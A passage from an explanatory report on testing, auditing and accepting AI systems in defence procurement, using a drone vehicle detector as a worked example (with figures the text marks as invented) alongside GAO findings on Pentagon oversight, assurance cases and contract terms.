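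Nobody has tested whether following the 44 requirements makes a real audit better. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest asking several auditors to examine the same system and comparing their conclusions. If three teams found that the ministry's detector met clause (b) and two found that it didn't, the audit's result would depend partly on which team the ministry hired.

### Test tools that their developers stop updating

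Auditors and testers often rely on open-source tools. In August 2026, four of the same researchers published *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well developers maintain such tools. They examined the public code of 28 tools released between 2016 and 2025, and classed a tool as active if somebody had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had closed it to further changes.

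The researchers estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years and that only 30% are still active after five. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is maintained. CleverHans, a library for attack testing, was inactive even though more than 6,400 GitHub users had bookmarked it.

An inactive tool may still work well. For clause (d), the ministry may even prefer a tool that never changes, because it can run the same test before and after an update to the detector. An inactive tool becomes a problem when it no longer runs with the software used to build new models, or when it lacks newly discovered attacks. A detector that stays in service for ten years will probably outlast the active development of whatever tool the ministry chooses, so the ministry should keep a copy of the tool and the software it depends on, and budget for a replacement.

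The study counts only public changes, so it would miss a private copy that a supplier keeps up to date. It also does not measure quality. An active tool can still have poor default settings, like those that made one attack in a popular library look far weaker than it was. Most of the tools test neural networks against altered inputs, and few support language models.

### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

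In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees trials of new weapons. From January to June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effects. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), draws on staffing data, documents and interviews with officials.

Military Times (2026) reports the main figures from the review. Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The office therefore had about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, not counting military staff and contractors.

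The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Military Times reports that they also pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Such gaps matter for drones, since it takes an expert to tell whether jamming or a software bug caused a crash.

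Fast-track programmes get the least central oversight. In February 2026 the central oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. Action officers feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. The other 95 or so may still run their own tests, but they fall outside the rule that the office's director must approve any exception to the US manual on testing AI. The figures don't show how many of the 95 involve AI.

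In his memo on the cuts, Hegseth called for the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, projected savings of $300 million a year, and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. The oversight list is shorter partly because of the cuts and partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

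GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised questions for Congress, such as whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. The department replied with technical comments. Congress had ordered the office to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, on how the reorganisation affected testing. The office had not delivered that report by May, and in June it was still analysing its workload and staffing.

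Staffing records are strong evidence that the office can check less than before. The evidence that worse weapons will reach troops is weaker, because it rests on the expectations of staff who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs. GAO did not identify a faulty system that testing had missed, but this is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers would also discover fewer of the faults it had missed.

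### Three people in a ten-person office

The job of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division includes building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy of making AI safe and trustworthy.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

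The restructuring followed a change in August 2025, when the AI office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the research chief. Critics warned that this move could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the move let the office work faster and concentrate on delivering AI across the department. Both could be right, because an office can deliver more systems while checking each one less.

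GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

- Seven said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

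The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO warns that its ten cases are not representative. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't knows" would be consistent with a true share of 7% to 65%. The respondents were also describing their own programmes. The survey took place in summer 2025, so some may have arranged monitoring since.

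GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, but that does not guarantee action. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information.

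### Closed models and missing experts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a wider study of how the US government buys AI, describes some of the same problems. Auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials there and at the Department of Commerce. Four of the purchases were military, including Project Maven.

Officials at all five agencies named the same six problems, including data rights, scarce experts, unclear requirements and slow contracting. This agreement partly reflects GAO's method. GAO picked problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then checked them with all five, which excluded problems peculiar to one or two agencies. The sample was also small and deliberately chosen, so it does not represent federal purchases as a whole.

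Even experienced buyers had problems with access. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contract staff to settle what rights to data and software they needed, and still wanted more training afterwards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from images, but could not share the outputs with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. In GAO's survey of ten AI uses, the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little information about their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps had no access to the department's responsible AI tools on classified systems.

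These accounts come from buyers, so they leave out suppliers' reasons for withholding information, which can include legitimate trade secrets. But officials and the practitioners in the auditing survey raised similar concerns about access despite having little else in common, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one agency or type of product.

A buyer that gets access still needs staff who can use it. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials buying software to help process benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. Officials at the US cybersecurity agency reported delays because they lacked data scientists and security specialists. A defence ministry with the same shortages may write a robustness requirement that nobody can test, or may later accept the supplier's own account of the test results.

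### Requirements without numbers

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the programme needed. Similarly, a supplier whose contract sets no detection rate for snow does not breach it if the rate falls to 30%. Officials are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also give several suppliers small contracts and test their products before making larger commitments.

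A buyer cannot take the missing numbers from a standard test. Officials at NIST told GAO that universal, well-defined tests for AI do not yet exist, because the systems are so varied and complex. Britain's JSP 936 has a similar gap because its supporting tools are unfinished.

Buyers can also lose findings that they don't record. FEMA's officials found that their damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions missing from its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of these findings. The agency later extended its use of the supplier by 12 months, so a colleague using the same contract in a new region might have to rediscover the weakness after a disaster.

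None of the four agencies, which included the Department of Defense, required staff to record such lessons. GAO recommended that all four require it, and all agreed.

### Speed as a reason for testing less

Officials at all five agencies said that ordinary contracting was too slow for AI. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that a contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. Delays can also weaken test evidence, because if the ministry tests a detector during the competition and receives it two years later, the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

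Buying faster can limit testing. For another product, which helps communities plan for disasters, FEMA could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. This saved time but limited the terms FEMA could add, and officials could not require the supplier to carry out tests after the award.

Hegseth defends this kind of trade as policy. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Military Times reports. The argument has some force, because troops without a detector miss vehicles too. A detector that finds 70% of them this year may save more lives than one that finds 90% in three years. But this assumes that the detector finds 70% in the places where troops will use it. If nobody has tested it in snow, the figure there could be 30%, and crews who trust the screen may search less carefully than they would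 have without it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many serious faults independent testers would have caught, which none of these studies measured. GAO could make a rough estimate by comparing the faults that troops report after fielding in the 15 or so fast-track programmes that the test office oversees with those in the 95 that it does not. It would have to allow for the office having chosen riskier programmes to oversee, since these could show more faults even if the oversight was working.

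## Combining the evidence in an acceptance decision

When the ministry decides whether to accept its vehicle detector, it may have a proof about small pixel changes, a table of weather results, a red team's report and a crew's complaints about the screen. These describe different things in different units, so they can't be added up into one score. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It records which result supports which part of the requirement, and what could still be wrong.

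### From a claim to its evidence

The authors start with one claim and divide it until each part is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle. Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 80% of vehicles in fog with visibility down to 1 km. A test supports this only if four narrower claims hold:

- the test images really show visibility of 1 km;
- the vehicles in them resemble those the drones will look for;
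- the detector found enough of them to reach the pass mark;
- the tested model is the one installed on the drone.

The evidence would be visibility readings, a list of vehicle types, the scores and the hashes of the model files. Assumptions, such as a clean lens, and any doubts are also recorded.

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes evidence that a claim is false, which rebuts it, from evidence that the argument for it is weak, which undercuts it. A crew's report that the detector missed most lorries in fog rebuts the claim. If testers took their visibility readings at an airfield 20 km away, the claim may still be true, but the ministry no longer has evidence for it. The ministry would need a better detector or a narrower claim in the first case, but only a better test in the second.

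*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for assuring a single machine learning component. The six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made pattern of argument. At verification, for example, they must support every requirement with a test or a proof, and show that the people checking the model were sufficiently independent of those who built it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. A supplier can use that published case as a template.

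York's method takes the requirements for the whole system as given. A supplier could follow it and still deliver a useless detector, because the ministry's original clauses set no limit on false alarms. So somebody also has to make a case for the whole system.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way to combine the evidence for the US Department of Defense. The top claim in their assurance case is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Before testing, the developers define narrower claims, the evidence each one needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case, and monitor and reassess it in service. A single case also brings together reviews that departments usually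 run separately. When the reviews are separate, security staff may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and a printed pattern that could make the robot swerve may go untested.

However, Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no thresholds, test methods or roles. A programme could complete every step and still accept weak evidence.

For national security buyers, Powell and Oswald (2024), in the Alan Turing Institute report *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, propose putting the evidence in a system card. Its six parts cover a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for review. Buyer and supplier fill in the card together and must justify each performance measure and how they broke down the results, so a supplier who reports only an average has to explain why.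 Different people then assess the card. Powell and Oswald drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, but left trials on real purchases to others. They acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of expertise and staff, and that suppliers may not share everything.

The ministry could use York's method for the detector, the American framework for the drone, data link and crew, and a system card as the file that the approving official reads.

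### Arguing for a decision already made

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how the manufacturers took four years to write the safety case without involving anyone at the aircraft's base. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the risks still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to the inquiry report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

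The main objection to assurance cases is that people who write one to get a system approved will look for evidence in its favour. Hawkins attributes this criticism to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who also objects that teams write cases after the design is finished and treat them as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend the method, reject the idea that teams only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but call the risk of bias credible.

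The best replies work even if the people writing the case remain biased. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will argue for their system as strongly as they can, and balances this with a systematic search for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds the countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the ministry's detector, someone writing a countercase would try to show that it misses too many vehicles in fog. They might ask crews where it fails, choose the worst valley on the map and check whether the test vehicles were all parked in the open.

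Outside reviewers tend to arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawkins therefore asks developers to look for challenges each time they divide a claim, before they build more of the argument on it.

The ministry should also keep a record of the doubts it dismisses. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and presents a standard card for this purpose. For the crew's report about fog, the card would record who the crew were, their experience, the version of the model and the visibility. It would also give the reason for accepting or dismissing the doubt, the remaining risk, and the events that should reopen the question. A later reviewer could then see whether the ministry dismissed the report for a good reason. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but not yet in user studies, so it isn't clear whether the cards help people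 find more faults.

Fixing the criteria in advance is probably the easiest safeguard. If the ministry sees a score of 72% in fog before setting a pass mark, 70% will look reasonable. The ministry may still have a good reason to change a threshold later, but an official outside the programme should approve the change, and the file should show the old and new figures.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. Writing the case in-house would help the ministry understand its own system, but its staff may want the detector as much as the supplier does. One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees warned about "marking your own homework favourably". The reviewers therefore need to come from outside the programme, even if people inside it write the case.

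### Who does the work and who signs

The table shows one way for the ministry to divide the work so that nobody approves their own evidence.

| Step | Who does the work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claims before tender | Operators, testers and contract staff | Senior officer of the unit that will use the system |
| Grade the rigour | Safety and security specialists | An official outside the programme |
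| Agree access and data rights | Contract staff, lawyers and testers | Head of procurement and the supplier |
| Run supplier tests | Supplier's engineers | Supplier's chief engineer |
| Run independent tests | Test agency, on withheld data | Head of the test agency |
| Challenge the case | Reviewers with no stake in the purchase | Lead reviewer, with a list of open doubts |
| Decide | Programme manager recommends | The official who owns the risk |
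| Monitor, retest and renew | Operating unit and test agency | A named officer for each trigger |

The rigour should depend on how much harm an error could do and what safeguards could prevent that harm. If an analyst checks every detection, independent tests on withheld data may be enough. If detections help to aim a weapon, the ministry should add a countercase and an inspection of the model's parameters. Hawkins and colleagues likewise want independence to increase with the potential harm, from separate data to separate teams or organisations. They allow less rigour where a conventional backup exists, but warn that people can rely too much on automation. The ministry therefore shouldn't count the analyst as a safeguard without testing the analyst.

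Most of the remaining steps depend on the contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, finds that Britain's standard defence terms suit patents and technical documents better than trained models. The ministry's contract should include:

- **Access:** rights to inspect the training data, parameters, evaluation data and settings, and to send in an independent auditor.
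- **Withheld data:** a ban on the supplier seeing the independent test dataset. The US Department of Defense has programmes appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain and withhold test data.
- **Faults:** a duty to report and fix them, and to save a dated copy of the system whenever it causes harm.
- **Continuity:** copies of the model and data with a neutral third party, known as escrow, and minimum notice before the supplier withdraws or changes the service.
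- **Supply chain:** the name of every outside model and component, and the countries where the computing takes place.
- **Upkeep:** a protected budget for monitoring, retraining and retests.

Escrow lets the ministry recover the model if the supplier fails or refuses to cooperate, but testers still need access to the parameters before acceptance. The ministry has to settle most of these terms at the start because procurement rules often limit changes after award, as Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* points out. The original contract should therefore allow for new regions, sensors and retests.

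Supplier and independent tests should complement each other. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes modular cases, in which a supplier guarantees a component's behaviour under stated assumptions and the buyer shows that those assumptions hold. For example, the detector's supplier might guarantee a detection rate with a clean lens, and the ministry would then have to show that crews can keep the lens clean.

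To speed up retesting, CSIS proposes a shorter review for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of operation, and a full review for material updates, such as a new model design. Even the shorter review should include a regression test in every named condition, because retraining can lower the detection rate in some of them.

### The completed file for the vehicle detector

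Before the tender, the ministry corrected its clauses. It set 95% confidence for (b) and (c), defined fog as visibility down to 1 km at distances up to 300 metres, and capped false alarms at one an hour. The results below are invented.

| Clause | Evidence chosen | Result | Remaining doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 90% of vehicles overall | 2,000 withheld vehicles from 200 flights | 1,854 found (93%); pass mark 92% | The weather in service may differ from the test | Met |
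| (b) 80% in each named condition | Real footage of six conditions, each sample worth 300 independent vehicles | 85% to 93% in five conditions, 72% in fog at 1 km; pass mark 84% | Combinations, such as snow with a dirty lens | Failed in fog, met in the other five |
| (c) 70% against printed patterns | Attacks built on substitute models, then a trial with 200 vehicles | 78% found in digital tests, 82% in the printed trial | A better attack may exist, and no proof sets a minimum | Accepted for 12 months |
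| (d) Retest after every change of model or sensor | Contract terms, file hashes and a rehearsed update | Retest finished in nine days; hashes matched | No trigger for a new region or new enemy vehicles | Met, with triggers added |

The detector also produced 130 false alarms in 200 hours of footage, or 0.65 an hour, which is within the limit.

The detector passed clause (a) despite the fog because only 120 of the 2,000 vehicles stood in fog with visibility between 1 and 2 km. It found 86 of those (72%) and 1,768 of the other 1,880 (94%). The pass mark of 92% allows for correlation between results for vehicles filmed on the same flight. With ten vehicles per flight and a correlation of 0.2, the sample gave about as much information as 714 independent vehicles.

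The failure in clause (b) is unlikely to be due to chance. A detector with a true detection rate of 80% would score 72% or lower on fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. In an extra test at 2 km visibility, the detector found 88% of vehicles, enough to pass. The ministry has no separate passing result for visibility between 1 and 2 km, so it accepts the detector only for visibility of 2 km or more.

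Crews also need a way to follow this restriction. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector has passed its tests only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it is too dark. The ministry could fit a visibility sensor that triggers a warning in thick fog, so that analysts know to search the video themselves. If the sensor can overstate visibility by a quarter, the warning should come on at a reading of 2.5 km, because the true visibility may be only 2 km.

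Clause (c) assumes that an opponent does not have access to the detector's parameters. The ministry's red team also attacked the detector using its parameters, and detection fell to 55%. An opponent could suddenly gain this access by recovering a crashed drone, so the loss of a drone triggers an immediate review.

The other added triggers are a new region, new enemy vehicles and a weekly detection rate below the agreed limit. CSIS recommends naming the person who decides on retraining when each trigger occurs. Otherwise, the operating unit and the programme office may each assume that the other is watching the figures.

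The official who owns the risk signs an acceptance that expires after 12 months. The supplier can submit an improved detector for fog at any time. The ministry could hold back part of the payment until an improved detector passes, if the contract allows it.

### When results disagree

Suppose the supplier has used randomised smoothing to certify that, in most test images, no change within a small radius can make the detector lose the vehicles. The same smoothed detector finds only 72% of vehicles in fog. Both results can be correct, because fog changes an image far more than the certificate covers. The result on the fog footage determines whether the detector meets clause (b), because that clause is about fog.

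Two results conflict only if they concern the same claim. For example, a verifier might prove that no small rectangle can hide the vehicle in a certain image, and an attacker might then find one that does. Testers should run the altered image on the delivered hardware. If the system fails to detect the vehicle and the rectangle is within the stated limits, the proof does not hold for the delivered system. The ministry should then distrust the tool's other proofs until somebody finds the cause.

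The supplier might report 86% in fog where the ministry measured 72%. The two sides should first compare the model version, alarm threshold, visibility and distance used in each test. If these match, they should use the ministry's figure, because the supplier could not tune the detector to the images the ministry withheld. They should not average the two figures, because the result, 79%, would not describe performance in either test.

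A realistic trial can also contradict a larger test. Suppose a crew finds 28 of 30 vehicles in thick fog. With a true rate of 72%, a result that good would occur less than one time in 200, so the trial probably differed from the test in some other way. The flight logs might show that the drone passed each vehicle twice. If misses on the two passes are independent, the crew should see about 1 − 0.28² = 92% of vehicles at least once. Clause (b) concerns the detector, so it would still not be met, but the trial would suggest requiring two passes in thick fog as a new condition of use, if further tests confirmed the benefit.

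Some researchers propose calculating an overall confidence from all the evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer a plausible example rather than an experiment. The calculation is difficult partly because tests can share weaknesses. Two tests that each miss a certain fault 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they use the same footage. The ministry is better off judging each clause separately and writing down why one result outweighs another.

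### A certificate or a list of conditions

A pass-or-fail certificate is easy to understand and compare. Other buyers can reuse it, and a supplier can't negotiate to have a failure recorded as a minor caveat. Conditions on a system's use are harder to maintain, because people have to keep following them when crews change, the system moves to a new region or commanders are in a hurry. CSIS suggests that a civilian AI assurance certificate could qualify suppliers for defence work, with extra military requirements on top. Britain already requires a basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some defence contracts. But finding enough assessors may be difficult. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports limits on both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

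Traditional safety certification is also poorly suited to machine learning. Many safety standards grade each function by risk and list the engineering measures required at each grade. At the strictest grade, the target is one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that trained models for common classification tasks were wrong between one time in 10 and one time in 1,000. Even the best of those models would need to fail at least ten times less often to meet the target. The standards also don't quantify how effective each software measure is, so nobody can say which machine learning measures would be equivalent.

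If the ministry gave a single verdict on the whole requirement, it would have to reject the detector, and crews would lose a tool that works in clear weather, snow and rain. Lowering the threshold until the detector passed would hide its failure in fog. Haddon-Cave, drawing on the views of York academics, notes that systems normally enter service with limitations. The sensible compromise is to apply a strict pass or fail to each named condition and accept the detector for the conditions it passes. However, if crews could not reliably recognise or avoid thick fog, the ministry should reject the detector.

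### Urgent purchases and closed models

Since April 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS. A buyer who starts in May and finishes in July will have no new footage of snow. Britain's AI Model Arena, which opened in March 2026, lets suppliers test models against defence tasks and could produce some evidence sooner, but tests that need new snow footage would still have to wait for winter.

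A buyer with an urgent need can waive a test, but should not record it as passed. If the ministry needs the detector in July, it can accept the detector for summer use and record snow as untested. The waiver should name the official who approved it, the reason and the precautions crews must take. It should also expire on a fixed date, such as 1 November, unless the detector has passed in snow by then. Without an expiry date, emergency use can become permanent. Snow needs more caution than thick fog, because the ministry knows that the detector finds 72% of vehicles in thick fog but has no figure for snow.

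Suppliers may restrict access to the model or its data. Powell and Oswald advise buyers to fill in what they can and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. A contractual promise that the training data are clean may help, but it won't reveal a backdoor, and it mostly gives the ministry a claim for damages after something goes wrong. The ministry might accept a closed model that suggests where an analyst should look, but refuse the same model for aiming a weapon. It should set these limits before the tender so that they apply equally to a favoured bidder.

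Some suppliers also restrict how customers use their products. Hogan Lovells describes a fictional British case in which the armed forces urgently buy a tool for sorting sensor data. The supplier bans using it to select targets and can suspend the service if the customer breaks the rule. Later, another contractor connects the tool to a system used for operational decisions, and its output helps direct a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, while the supplier argues that the use came too close to targeting.

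A supplier's right to suspend the service is also a robustness problem for the ministry, because a detector that works in fog and snow could still be switched off during a mission. The ministry and the supplier should agree the permitted uses before award and build them into access permissions and audit logs, since a phrase such as "no lethal targeting" is hard to apply once several systems share the data. The contract should require notice before any suspension, and the operational trial should include a sudden loss of the service, with the crew continuing the search by eye.
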